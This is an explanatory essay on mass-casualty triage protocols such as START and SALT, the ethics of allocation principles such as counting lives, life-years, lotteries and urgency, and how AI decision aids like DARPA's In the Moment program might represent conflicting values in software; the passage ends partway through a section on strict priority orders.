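# How AI decision aids should handle value tradeoffs in mass-casualty triage

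## What triage protocols decide and what they leave to judgment

Mass-casualty triage means sorting injured people and deciding the order of their treatment and evacuation when there are too many for the medical staff, supplies or equipment immediately available. A bombing or a train crash can create that shortage even in a city with good hospitals, and on a battlefield, two badly wounded soldiers and one medic may be enough. Ordinary emergency care aims at the best outcome for each patient. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), written by a US committee, says that in a mass-casualty incident the emphasis moves to the best outcome for the greatest number.

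Few responders see mass-casualty incidents often enough to become practiced at them, so they train on protocols, which are short flowcharts that turn a few observations into a color-coded category. Developers have begun to add decision aids, software that recommends triage choices or makes them. The designer of such an aid has to deal with the flowcharts' errors and with the choices the flowcharts don't cover. Experienced medics can make those choices differently even when they agree on every medical fact.

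### START and SALT

The best-known protocol is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which the fire department of Newport Beach, California, and a hospital in the same county introduced in 1983. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most popular disaster triage system in the world. It allows a responder less than 60 seconds per casualty (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022, *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*). The responder makes up to five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that yields a category. The thresholds below follow the flowchart in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment* (Bhalla, Frey and colleagues, 2015).

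1. Walking. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag (minor).
2. Breathing. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder repositions the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe gets a black tag (deceased); one who starts to breathe gets a red tag (immediate).
3. Breathing rate. More than 30 breaths a minute means a red tag.
4. Circulation. If the responder feels no pulse at the wrist, or if color takes more than two seconds to return to skin after pressure (capillary refill), the casualty gets a red tag and the responder controls any bleeding.
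5. Following commands. A casualty who cannot follow a simple command gets a red tag. One who can gets a yellow tag (delayed).

All five checks concern the casualty's body, not the number of other casualties, the blood supply on hand or the distance to a surgeon. A soldier who is breathing but has a head wound that no treatment on the scene could help gets the same red tag as one whom a tourniquet would save.

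SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) is the newer American protocol, and it takes available resources into account. A 2008 committee reviewed nine existing systems, concluded that none was validated well enough for a national guideline, and built SALT from parts of them. The responder first tells everyone who can walk to go to a named place and everyone else to wave. The responder then assesses casualties individually, starting with those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding. Those who wave come second and the walkers last. The walkers still need to be examined because some will have serious injuries.

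The responder first gives each casualty any lifesaving treatment that is quick, within the responder's training and possible with the supplies at hand. These treatments are controlling major bleeding, opening the airway, giving a child two rescue breaths, releasing air trapped under pressure in the chest, and injecting an antidote. A casualty who is still not breathing is classed as dead. For everyone else, the responder checks whether the casualty obeys commands or moves with purpose, has a pulse in a limb, is breathing without distress, and has any major bleeding under control. A casualty who meets all four criteria is classed as "minimal" if the injuries are minor and "delayed" if they are not. If the casualty fails any of them, the responder asks a question that START lacks, which the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* words as "Likely to survive given current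 resources?" Casualties judged likely to survive are classed as "immediate", and the rest are classed as "expectant" and given a gray tag.

Immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant are also the standard categories of US military triage. WikEM's *Mass casualty incident triage*, an entry in an online reference for emergency physicians, describes immediate casualties as having problems such as respiratory distress, uncontrolled bleeding or shock. Delayed casualties have serious injuries but adequate breathing and circulation, and can follow commands. Minimal casualties are the walking wounded. Expectant casualties are alive but unlikely to survive with the resources at hand; they receive comfort care, and responders may reassess them if more help arrives. Studies of START often label its black category "dead or expectant", which doesn't distinguish people who are beyond saving from those who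 might be saved with more resources.

### How accurately protocols sort casualties

Researchers count both under-triage, which puts a casualty in a less urgent category than the injuries warrant, and over-triage, which puts a casualty in a more urgent one. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* gives the usual limits for routine trauma care as 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Allowing more over-triage makes sense when a needless red tag does little harm. In a mass-casualty incident, it takes a surgeon's time from someone else. The 2008 committee cites an earlier synthesis that found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor patient outcomes.

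| Test | Protocol | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, mostly simulations (Franc and colleagues) | START | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| US train crash of 2002, 132 patients (*Mass Casualty Triage*) | START | 48% | 49% | 2% |
| Records of 100 trauma patients (Bhalla and colleagues) | START | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| The same 100 records (Bhalla and colleagues) | SALT | 65% | 5% | 30% |

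The rows differ partly because they measure different things. In most of the 32 studies that Franc and colleagues reviewed, responders tagged actors, paper cases or virtual patients, and researchers compared the tags with an expected answer. In 22 of the studies, researchers did not report the source of that answer; in the rest, it was most often expert opinion. Such a test mainly measures whether people apply the flowchart as taught. Even by that measure, the share of correct tags ranged from 27% to 99%. Tags were correct least often for yellow patients (66%) and most often for green patients (87%).

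Bhalla and colleagues applied START and SALT to hospital records and compared the results with what had happened to each patient. They counted a patient as truly immediate if surgery, a transfusion, a chest tube or a similar procedure followed within 12 hours of arrival. START identified four of the 29 such patients, and SALT identified six. The study is small, and its patients arrived one at a time on ordinary days, but triage protocols also missed critically injured patients in data from a real attack. Wisnesky and colleagues report that when researchers applied three protocols to 208 victims of the London bombings of July 2005, all three performed identically, placing half of the critically injured and almost nobody else in the top category.

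In their review *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues (2025) found that no triage protocol was superior across all incidents. They also say AI makes sorting casualties faster and more precise, but their review is based on just four earlier reviews, only one of which was a systematic review of AI in triage.

### The choices that remain

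Even a protocol that sorted every casualty correctly would leave some decisions to the responder, including when to use the gray (expectant) tag. The 2008 committee wanted the boundary of this category to depend on the size of the incident, the resources available, and the responder's training and "comfort with using the category". A first responder may decline to use it and tag the casualty immediate until someone more senior arrives. Two responders can therefore both follow SALT and still tag the same casualty differently, one red (immediate) and the other gray. The flowchart also doesn't define numerically what makes a casualty "likely" to survive.

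*Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020) measured how closely three trained raters agreed when they sorted the records of 247 injured children as if each child were one of 10, 100 or 1,000 victims. Kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, ranged across pairs of raters from 0.37 to 0.59 with 10 victims and from 0.05 to 0.36 with 1,000. As the imagined incident grew, the raters moved more children into the minor category. The share they called expectant stayed about the same, even though SALT's designers meant that category to depend on resources. The raters may have been reluctant to give up on a child, or the records, which came from a single trauma center, may have included too few very grave injuries.

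Most protocols also leave open the order of treatment within a category. They treat all red tags alike, though the committee conceded that some patients within a category will need treatment sooner than others. If two surgeons have ten red-tagged patients, the flowchart doesn't specify whom to treat first. An exception is the Sacco Triage Method, a proprietary computer program that gives each casualty a numerical priority based on physiology and the resources in the area. Its creators compared it with START in simulations and found that it would yield more expected survivors, but they built and tested it on ordinary trauma patients, and both the method and the test relied on the same experts' judgments.

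SALT also leaves medics to judge when to move on. It permits only quick treatment on the first pass, but a medic treating a wound that keeps bleeding has to decide whether to spend two more minutes on it while other people lie unexamined. The decision is harder if some casualties are still missing. The committee designed SALT for a single scene with every casualty present at once, so it has no rule for weighing the patient in front of the medic against one nobody has found.

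The committee also left transport open, wanting more work on who should get the last seat before it would recommend anything. It observed that thirty victims and four ambulances present a different problem from thirty victims and sixteen ambulances. A bus may be able to take people with minor injuries, or an ambulance may carry a minor casualty alongside an immediate one.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

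Suppose a helicopter has room for one casualty. Casualty A has a 5% chance of living if left behind and a 20% chance if flown out. Casualty B has a 70% chance if left and a 95% chance if flown. Flying B gives 1.0 expected survivors (0.95 + 0.05), and flying A gives 0.9 (0.20 + 0.70). A medic who wants the most survivors would fly B, while one who believes the worst off should come first would fly A. They can agree on all four percentages and still disagree about whom to fly, so more scans or blood tests would not settle the matter. This is a value tradeoff, a choice on which two allocation principles (rules for who should get a scarce resource) disagree even when the medical facts are settled. Medics may also disagree about the chances of survival, and a decision aid can help with that much more easily than with a value tradeoff.

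Now suppose the medics learn that A's chance if flown is actually 50%. Flying A then gives 1.2 expected survivors, so both medics send A, though neither has changed their values. A more accurate prognosis can therefore resolve some disagreements that looked moral. It can also create new ones, by showing a medic that the casualty who looks worst is the one treatment would help least.

SALT's question about survival can produce both kinds of disagreement. The responder has to estimate the probability of survival, which is a factual matter, and decide how low it must be before resources go elsewhere, which is a value judgment. When raters disagree over a gray tag, the tag alone does not show whether they disagree about the estimate or the cutoff. An aid could display the two separately, with the estimate and its uncertainty on one line and the cutoff and who set it on another.

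Age can serve either as evidence about risk or as a principle for allocating care. The review *Management of mass casualty incidents* describes a test on 530,695 trauma patients in which researchers moved everyone over 60 in START's green category to yellow. This slightly improved the protocol's ability to predict death, from 0.846 to 0.855 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Age was used here as evidence about risk, which gave older patients higher priority. It becomes an allocation principle when the younger of two casualties gets the seat because they have more years ahead of them, and older patients then get lower priority. A program that takes age as an input can use it either way, and its user may be unable to tell which.

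The accuracy figures have a related problem because, as the 2008 committee pointed out, medicine has no accepted measure of whether a mass-casualty triage decision is correct. Researchers can check a forecast of death against the hospital record, but they cannot check the choice between A and B until someone has said what the choice was meant to achieve. The Sacco method's creators judged it by expected survivors. That aim is defensible and perhaps the most widely shared, but a responder who follows a ranking built to serve it has accepted a value judgment that someone else made before the incident.

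### From reminder to autonomous decision-maker

Current AI aids differ in how much of this they take over. Tools that keep records and prompt the medic take over relatively little. BATDOK, for example, which the US Air Force is developing further with the contractor BAE Systems, synchronizes a casualty's records from the point of injury to recovery. NextGen Defense reports that it also offers remote monitoring and AI support for spotting problems and setting priorities.

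Tools that advise on treatment go a step further, and several of the newest are for troops who have no medic with them. Drones have made evacuation slower and more dangerous, so a wounded soldier may depend for hours on whoever is nearby. The Ukrainian trauma surgeon Roman Kuziv leads the development of ALICE, an app that runs on Google's Gemini model. The user photographs the wound and answers questions, and the app returns step-by-step guidance, with voice prompts and separate modes for medics and non-medics. Ukrainian medics were testing it in the field in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI戰場醫療新突破* (葉, 2026). The report describes ALICE and a similar American tool, FieldCare GPT, as "decision assist", meant to support memory or help with a hard choice, not to replace medical staff.

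FieldCare GPT, from the University of Pittsburgh, is a chatbot that runs on a laptop without a network connection, because radio signals can give away a position. Its developers loaded it with 29 military medical sources. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) describes a pilot in which six expert referees judged the chatbot's answers to 14 questions and found 95.2% acceptable on average. The questions, on topics such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds, tested advice on treating a patient, which is a different skill from choosing between patients. Answers took 48 seconds on average, most of the minute that START allows per casualty, so the tool suits the long wait for evacuation better than initial triage.

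Higher on the scale, software ranks the casualties. ScienceBlog describes AI in use in Ukraine that decides who should get tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clot, or the painkiller ketamine when supplies run low. It weighs the severity of injuries, vital signs and the probability of survival. Those weights imply an answer to the case of A and B, whether or not anyone discussed it in those terms. In *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026), John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, expects AI-guided pathways that help "even non-clinical responders decide who needs care next". A responder without clinical training has little basis for questioning such a ranking, so the software's recommendation comes close to being the decision.

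At the top of the scale, the software decides and no person approves each choice. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, studies this case in its program In the Moment. The call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), excludes any approach that needs a human to make or supervise the difficult decisions. The program defines a difficult decision as one that has no right answer, that trusted decision-makers often disagree about, and that uncertainty, time pressure, scarcity and conflicting values all make harder. Developers therefore can't score a system against correct answers. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the program's alternative comes from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers accept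 an algorithm's outline if it falls within the spread of outlines that experts draw. However, the program's definition conflates disagreement with the lack of a right answer. Experts may disagree because some of them have the facts wrong, in which case a right answer exists and falling within their spread is weak evidence that a system decided well.

The program has four technical areas. Teams in the first measure attributes, which are a person's tendencies in making triage choices, and compute an alignment score for how closely a system matches them. Teams in the second build the decision-making algorithms. The third area covers evaluation, and the fourth covers policy, law and ethics. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the contractors, including Kitware for the algorithms and CACI for the evaluation. It also reports that the program's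 manager, Matt Turek, expected the work to support both semi-automated systems, which people can override, and fully automated ones. The plan gave 24 months to triage in small military units, where algorithms would match a group of trusted people, and then 18 months to mass-casualty triage, where they would match one individual. The second phase began in April 2025 with a wider scope. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes an extension to cybersecurity, where a defender must trade off the confidentiality of data against its integrity and availability.

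## Allocation principles and where they disagree

In the helicopter case, one medic wanted to save the most people and the other wanted to give priority to the worst off. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examine eight simple allocation principles, each with some record of use, in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. Software that ranks casualties applies one or more of these principles, so its developers need to know where the principles conflict.

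One case shows where most of these principles disagree. A surgical team has two hours and three casualties. Casualty A is 20 years old, needs both hours, and survives with probability 0.6 if treated and 0 if not. B and C are both about 60. Each needs one hour and survives with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.5 if not. The team can operate on A, or on both B and C. If they survive, A would live about 55 more years, and B and C about 20 each.

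| Rule | Whom the team treats | A's chance of survival | B's and C's chance (each) | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | B and C | 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Most life-years | A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Most urgent first | A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Equal chance of treatment | A, or B and C, by coin toss | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Equal chance of survival | A with probability 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
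| Weighted lottery, one ticket per person | A with probability 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.73 |

### Whether numbers count

Surgery adds 0.4 to B's chance of survival and 0.4 to C's, so treating both gains 0.8 expected lives, while treating A gains 0.6. A team that wants the most survivors treats B and C. This principle is appealing because it counts every life the same and doesn't require anyone to judge whose life will be longer, happier or more useful. As in the helicopter case, a better prognosis for A could reverse the choice.

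The best-known argument against counting lives comes from Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*. A supply of a drug can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. Taurek argues that if the drug belongs to David, he may keep it without wronging any of the five. If David may put his own survival first, a third party who owns the drug may take his side, so nobody has a duty to save the five merely because they are five. Taurek also questions whether five deaths are worse than one, asking for whom they would be worse, since each of the six would lose only his own life. In the same way, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person a 50% chance of being saved, even if the choice were between fifty people and one.

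Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may save himself because he is the one who would die. A stranger holding the drug loses nothing either way, so David's permission doesn't extend to the stranger. Parfit also argues that harms can be added up. We understand what it means for one person to suffer more from fifty headaches than from a single migraine. The sum means the same when fifty people have one headache each, and it can be larger than the migraine even though no one feels all of it. Parfit also rejects the claim that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

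Parfit's reply is persuasive when everyone stands to lose the same amount, but in the surgical case A loses a 0.6 chance of life if the team goes elsewhere, while B and C lose 0.4 each. When the casualties are compared one against one, A has the strongest claim, and B and C outweigh A only if their losses are added together. Parfit allows that a much greater harm to one person might outrank many much smaller ones, even if numbers count between equal harms. But calculation alone can't establish whether a loss of 0.6 is *much* greater than a loss of 0.4.

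Taurek also discusses a case closer to triage, in which a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a handful at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has the only ship. Taurek grants that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the ship is a public resource and the islanders could have agreed beforehand to save the larger number. If nobody knows where they will be during an eruption, that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. Medics and their supplies are usually a public resource too, so a policy of saving the most lives can be defended without holding that deaths add up. The defense is weaker for people who have always lived in the south and know they will be in the minority.

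### Equal and weighted lotteries

A lottery gives people equal chances at a good that can't be divided. Persad and colleagues note that it is quick, requires little knowledge about the recipients and is hard to corrupt. Their main objection is that it ignores too much, such as whether a person could gain 40 years of life or four months. They also reject the common substitute, first come, first served, because in practice it favors people who are wealthy, well informed or able to travel quickly. At a disaster site, it would favor casualties who can walk to the aid post, whom responders using SALT examine last.

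"Equal chances" also needs a definition. Saunders (2018), in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, distinguishes an equal chance of getting a vaccine from an equal chance of surviving, and warns that strict equality can produce much worse outcomes overall. In the surgical case, a coin toss gives all three patients equal access to the team but leaves A with a 30% chance of survival and B and C with 70% each. To equalize survival, the team would have to choose A nine times in ten, which would give each patient a 54% chance. Compared with always treating B and C, this lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.18.

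Parfit agrees there is something to be said for tossing a coin, but thinks five lives outweigh it. He argues that being in the smaller group is bad luck, and that leaving more to luck doesn't remove it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position between Parfit's and Taurek's. It holds that a coin toss may be right when the groups are nearly equal in size, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001, because the toss can then have more moral value than one extra life.

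A weighted lottery is another compromise. Each group gets a chance in proportion to its size, so A has a one-in-three chance and B and C together have a two-in-three chance. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's objection to coin tosses. If a rescuer is about to toss a coin between two people and then notices a third beside one of them, going ahead with the toss gives the third person no weight. Saunders answers that the rule of saving the larger group has a similar fault. If a fifth person joins the smaller side of a three-against-one conflict, the rescuer still saves the three. In a weighted lottery, the fifth person's arrival changes the odds from 75:25 to 60:40.

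The main argument against weighted lotteries is that chance has often already decided who is in the smaller group. Saunders describes a shipwreck in which four of five people reach a lifeboat and the fifth ends up alone in the water. If each was equally likely to be the one alone, a rule of saving the larger group gave everyone an 80% chance of rescue beforehand. A weighted lottery would have given everyone 68%, so all five had reason to reject it. A fisherman who always sails alone near a party of four has no such reason, because he knows the larger-group rule would leave him behind.

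Most mass-casualty scenes resemble the shipwreck, because where the fragments of a bomb land is largely luck. Soldiers at a small, remote outpost are closer to the fisherman. Adams objects more generally in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020) that the most plausible version of the weighted lottery fails to treat each person with equal respect. Anyone who programmed a weighted lottery would also have to decide how to allocate tickets. One ticket per person gives A a 33% chance of treatment, but allocating tickets in proportion to the expected lives gained (0.6 for A against 0.8 for the alternative) gives A 43%.

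### Years of life and their quality

Treating A gains 0.6 × 55 = 33 expected life-years, while treating B and C gains 0.8 × 20 = 16. A team that wants to save the most life-years therefore treats A, and would do so as long as A had more than about 27 years left. The argument for this principle is that living more years is valuable, so saving more of them is too. Unlike a count of survivors, the principle also reflects that a rescue giving someone four months is a smaller benefit than one giving them forty years.

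Persad and colleagues object that maximizing total life-years leaves out how those years are distributed among people. In the surgical case this makes no difference, because A is the youngest and also has the most years to gain. But if surgery would raise the chances of survival equally for a 30-year-old whose chronic illness leaves ten more years and a healthy 60-year-old with 25, maximizing life-years favors the 60-year-old, who has already lived twice as long. Tolchin (2020) raises the related problem of how COVID-19 triage can save the most lives without perpetuating racial, ethnic and socioeconomic inequities in health. A person may have a poor prognosis because their illness went untreated for years, and a rule that maximizes life-years would then disadvantage them again by lowering their priority for care.

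Some health systems adjust each year of life for its quality, usually with the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Persad and colleagues cite a British measure that rates moderately impaired mobility at 0.85, so ten years with it count the same as 8.5 years in perfect health. Health systems make this adjustment because patients care about more than staying alive. Without it, a year of permanent unconsciousness would count the same as a year of health.

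The strongest objection to maximizing QALYs is that it disadvantages disabled people. Suppose the team has one hour and must choose between B and a casualty D, who has the same age, injuries and prognosis as B but has used a wheelchair for years. Treating B gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 QALYs. If each year D lives with a wheelchair is weighted at 0.85, treating D gains 6.8. A team that maximized QALYs would choose B, though surgery would add just as many years to D's life. Persad and colleagues point out that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may reasonably value another year as much as anyone else does.

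Any weight below 1 gives D a weaker claim to rescue because of a disability unrelated to the injury. A defender might reply that the weights are averages and that better surveys could correct them, but this would remove D's disadvantage only if the corrected weight were 1. The objection is much weaker when a surgeon uses quality of life to compare two operations for the same patient, who can say what matters to them. Antidiscrimination law may also restrict using these weights to choose between patients.

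### Urgency and the worst off

Without surgery, A will certainly die, while B and C each have an even chance. A team that treats the most urgent case first treats A. Hospital emergency departments work largely this way. *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) describes the Manchester scale used in England and Scotland, which sorts patients into five levels of clinical urgency and sets a maximum wait for each, from zero to 240 minutes. Many people feel a duty to rescue someone in immediate danger of death. The sickest patient is also often the worst off overall, because healthier patients may recover unaided or get help later.

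Ranking patients by urgency alone ignores what treatment can achieve. If A's chance with surgery were 0.05, A would still be the most urgent case and the team would spend both hours on A. Persad and colleagues add that ranking patients by how sick they are *now* can be arbitrary. A patient with slowly progressing liver disease may look better today than an acutely ill patient but end up worse off if that patient gets the only liver. They conclude that treating the sickest first is flawed in itself and would leave it out of any system.

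That verdict concerns persistent shortages, such as organ shortages, and applies only partly to mass-casualty triage. Persad and colleagues accept that urgency makes more sense when scarcity is temporary. If a second surgical team will arrive in two hours and B and C can wait that long without much added risk, treating A first gives all three a good chance. If nobody else is coming, or if B and C are getting worse, treating A first takes time that B and C need. An aid that ranks by urgency therefore needs a forecast of when help will arrive, which START's five checks don't include.

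Being worst off can also mean having had the least life so far, so the youngest come first. That again favors A. Unlike priority by sex or race, priority by age can treat people equally over a lifetime, because everyone who reaches 60 was once 20 and had the benefit of the rule. But a strict version would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong because the 20-year-old has a developed personality and plans under way that other people have invested in. It would also treat a young patient with almost no chance of survival before an older one with an excellent chance.

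### Usefulness and desert

Suppose B is the only anesthetist within reach. Operating on B first might let the team save other people later, so even someone who cares only about the number of lives saved has a reason to choose B. Persad and colleagues call this instrumental value and accept giving priority for it in some public health emergencies, for example to workers who make vaccines. On this view, B's life isn't worth more than anyone else's. The danger is that someone has to decide who is useful. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated scarce dialysis machines considered social worth and favored parents and churchgoers.

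In war, usefulness often means return to duty. According to Winslow's encyclopedia entry *Triage* (1995, later revised), US commanders in North Africa during the Second World War had too little penicillin to treat both soldiers with infected wounds and those with gonorrhea. They gave it to the soldiers with gonorrhea, who could return to the fight sooner.

Butler (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, describes recent proposals to make "reverse triage" the general rule in a large war. Medics would first treat the soldiers who could return to duty most quickly, and the immediate category would lose its priority. The best argument for this is humanitarian. If winning quickly is the surest way to end the killing, returning soldiers to the fight may save more people than treating the worst wounds.

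Butler counters with the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely instruments. Reverse triage also means letting a patient die whom medics could save, which conflicts with their duty to do no harm, and it is in tension with international humanitarian law, which seems to favor treating patients by medical need. Butler finds it easier to justify when a war is just in both its cause and its conduct. The humanitarian argument depends on the war being just in this way and on a prediction that returning a few soldiers to combat will shorten it. A medic at an aid post can't easily judge either. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, recommends that commanders endorse ethical guidance before a conflict so that clinicians don't have to settle such questions case by case.

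Under the principle of desert, a patient's past conduct affects their priority. Suppose A caused the crash by driving drunk, and B and C were in the other car. Someone who gives weight to desert would say that an unavoidable loss should fall on the person who caused it. But a team at the roadside can't establish guilt. It may not know that A's brakes failed or that someone else was driving, and withholding surgery could be a far heavier penalty than a court would impose.

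Desert can also count in a patient's favor. Persad and colleagues discuss this under reciprocity, such as priority for past organ donors and for volunteers who took risks in vaccine research. They would limit it to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses. Finding out who has earned priority can take time and involve intrusive questions about how people have lived, and rewarding them doesn't by itself produce further health benefits.

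### Why no single principle is enough

Persad and colleagues call an allocation principle insufficient if it ignores a relevant consideration and flawed if it relies on an irrelevant one. They classify only "first come, first served" and "sickest first" as flawed. The surgical case shows why several of the others are insufficient. Counting lives ignores the 40-year difference in age, counting life-years ignores that treating A withholds help from two people instead of one, and tossing a coin ignores both.

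Persad and colleagues' own proposal, the complete lives system, combines five principles: youngest first (modified to favor adolescents and young adults over infants), prognosis, saving the most lives, lotteries between roughly equal candidates, and, in public health emergencies, instrumental value. People between about 15 and 40 get the best chances. A, who is 20, is in that group, but the principle of saving the most lives favors B and C. Persad and colleagues give no formula for weighing the principles and call the system a framework, "not an algorithm". They say it is unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who might each live another ten. A developer who wanted to use the system would have to choose the weights.

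The system is also hard to apply at a disaster scene. Persad and colleagues designed it for persistently scarce treatments, and they cite as an advantage that identity documents establish age quickly. An unconscious casualty may have no documents, and an estimate from appearance could easily be off by ten years. Critics also call the system ageist. The reply that everyone gets to be young once is reasonable for a policy that lasts a lifetime, but it is less convincing to a 60-year-old who grew up under a different policy and never benefited from this one.

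### How utilitarian triage really is

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. People apply the label to triage because responders may pass over a casualty who would take up all their time in order to save several others. A US military surgical text of 1917, which Winslow quotes, advised that "the greatest good of the greatest number must be the rule". The Sacco method, which ranks patients to maximize expected survivors, also fits the utilitarian description well.

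However, a thorough utilitarian would count more than survivors. Other things being equal, they would treat A, because 33 life-years are better than 16, and they would also consider quality of life and who depends on each casualty. Official guidance rules out much of this. *Ethical Dilemmas in Disaster Medicine* (Karadag and Hakan, 2012) cites the World Medical Association's 1994 statement on disasters, which tells physicians to save the greatest number of lives but to consider only patients' medical status when selecting whom to treat. The statement also requires compassion and pain relief for people the team can't save.

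Triage officers also may not take certain actions, no matter how many lives those actions would save. *Triage in a Pandemic* compares two ways of saving four patients. A team may treat the four before a fifth patient whose injuries would take up all its resources. But if the four later need transplants, nobody may kill a healthy visitor to the clinic for her organs, even though four people would again live and one would die.

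Historians of triage disagree about whether its main tradition is egalitarian or utilitarian. Napoleon's chief medical officer, Dominique Jean Larrey, insisted on treating the most seriously wounded first regardless of rank, a rule based on urgency and equality. Baker and Strosberg, in *Triage and Equality* (1992), argue that egalitarian triage is widely and successfully practiced on battlefields and in emergency rooms and intensive care units, while utilitarian triage has appeared only sporadically. *Triage in a Pandemic* agrees about intensive care but holds that paramedics and emergency rooms favor utility when there are many casualties.

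Part of this dispute is over classification. A medic who first treats people who will die without help but survive with it ignores rank and wealth, as an egalitarian would, and usually also saves the most people. Only a case like that of A, B and C shows which aim the medic puts first. Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* describes triage in a third way, as aiming to avoid the worst outcome rather than to maximize anything.

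In the field, responders may not follow any of these theories closely. *Triage in Action*, a review of recent military mass-casualty incidents, found that in 93% of cases responders did not use the formal tools with colored tags and five categories. They preferred simpler categories, such as urgent and nonurgent. Under that scheme, A is clearly urgent, but whether B and C are urgent depends on how the medic regards a 50% chance of dying.

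## Ways to represent conflicting principles in software

Because no single principle is enough, a developer has to decide what the program returns when two principles conflict. There are at least seven ways to do this, and hospitals and governments already use several to ration care. These methods give different answers in the surgical case, where the team can operate on A and gain 0.6 expected lives and 33 life-years, or operate on B and C and gain 0.8 expected lives and 16 life-years.

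| Design | What goes in | What comes out for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | A few bedside findings | A tag for each casualty, with no order among equal tags |
| Hard constraints | The options, and rules that forbid some of them | B and C, if a rule demands a 65% chance of survival with surgery |
| Strict priority order | A ranked list of principles | B and C if lives come first, A if life-years do |
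| Weighted sum | A score on each principle, and a weight for each | B and C if lives get more than about 67% of the weight |
| Penalty | A score for the situation, a set of preferred attributes, and a penalty strength | Either, depending on the penalty strength |
| Voting or bargaining | Moral theories, and a degree of confidence in each | The option with more confidence behind it, or a lottery |
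| Menu | The options and their effects | Both options, with 0.2 lives set against 17 life-years |

### Fixed protocols and hard constraints

Anyone can audit a fixed protocol such as START, and it works without a computer. But it can't choose between patients who all have red tags.

A protocol's value choices lie in its cutoffs and in the questions it omits. Listing principles at the top doesn't show how the steps apply them. One team describes turning the German and Austrian guidelines for intensive care during COVID-19 into decision trees in the symposium proceedings *Artificial Intelligence – Application in Life Sciences and Beyond* (2021). The Austrian guideline names four principles (justice, avoiding harm, doing good and patient autonomy) but doesn't connect them to individual decisions, so a doctor who objects to one branch of the tree can't tell which principle it serves.

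New York's 2015 guideline for rationing ventilators sets priority using cutoffs on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives up to four points for failure in each of six organ systems. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), a patient with a score of 7 is red and gets a ventilator first. A patient with a score of 8 is yellow, gets one only if any are left, and can lose it to a red patient who arrives later. Patients with scores of 7 and 8 may nevertheless have nearly the same chance of survival.

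Hard constraints remove options before any ranking starts. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* describes an influenza protocol that applies inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and a minimum chance of survival, and only then sets priorities among the remaining patients. Some constraints are physical and apply regardless of anyone's values, such as whether a helicopter can reach a casualty. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (2025) presents a framework for planning battlefield evacuation that takes account of airspace control, distance to care and the aircraft available.

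Moral constraints work best for prohibiting acts that are never permissible, such as using a casualty's race to set priority or killing one person for their organs. They work badly as a substitute for judgments of degree. A rule requiring at least a 65% chance of survival excludes A, who has a 60% chance, before the program takes A's 55 remaining years into account. An error of five percentage points in the survival estimate would be enough to cause this exclusion.

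Constraints can also fail in a new setting. According to the review *COVID-19: instruments for the allocation of mechanical ventilators*, most instruments for rationing ventilators exclude patients with severe trauma. That may be reasonable in a pandemic, but after a bombing the same rule would exclude many of the people the team came to treat. A set of constraints can also rule out every option. If a rule forbids leaving any red-tagged casualty untreated and there are two of them for one surgeon, the designer still has to add a priority order that specifies which rule the program should break first.

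### Strict priority orders

Under a strict priority order, the program compares options on the most important principle and uses the next one only to break a tie. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a draft that worked this way, with short-term prognosis first, then life-years saved, then social utility, which favored health and social workers. This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide how many life-years a life is worth.

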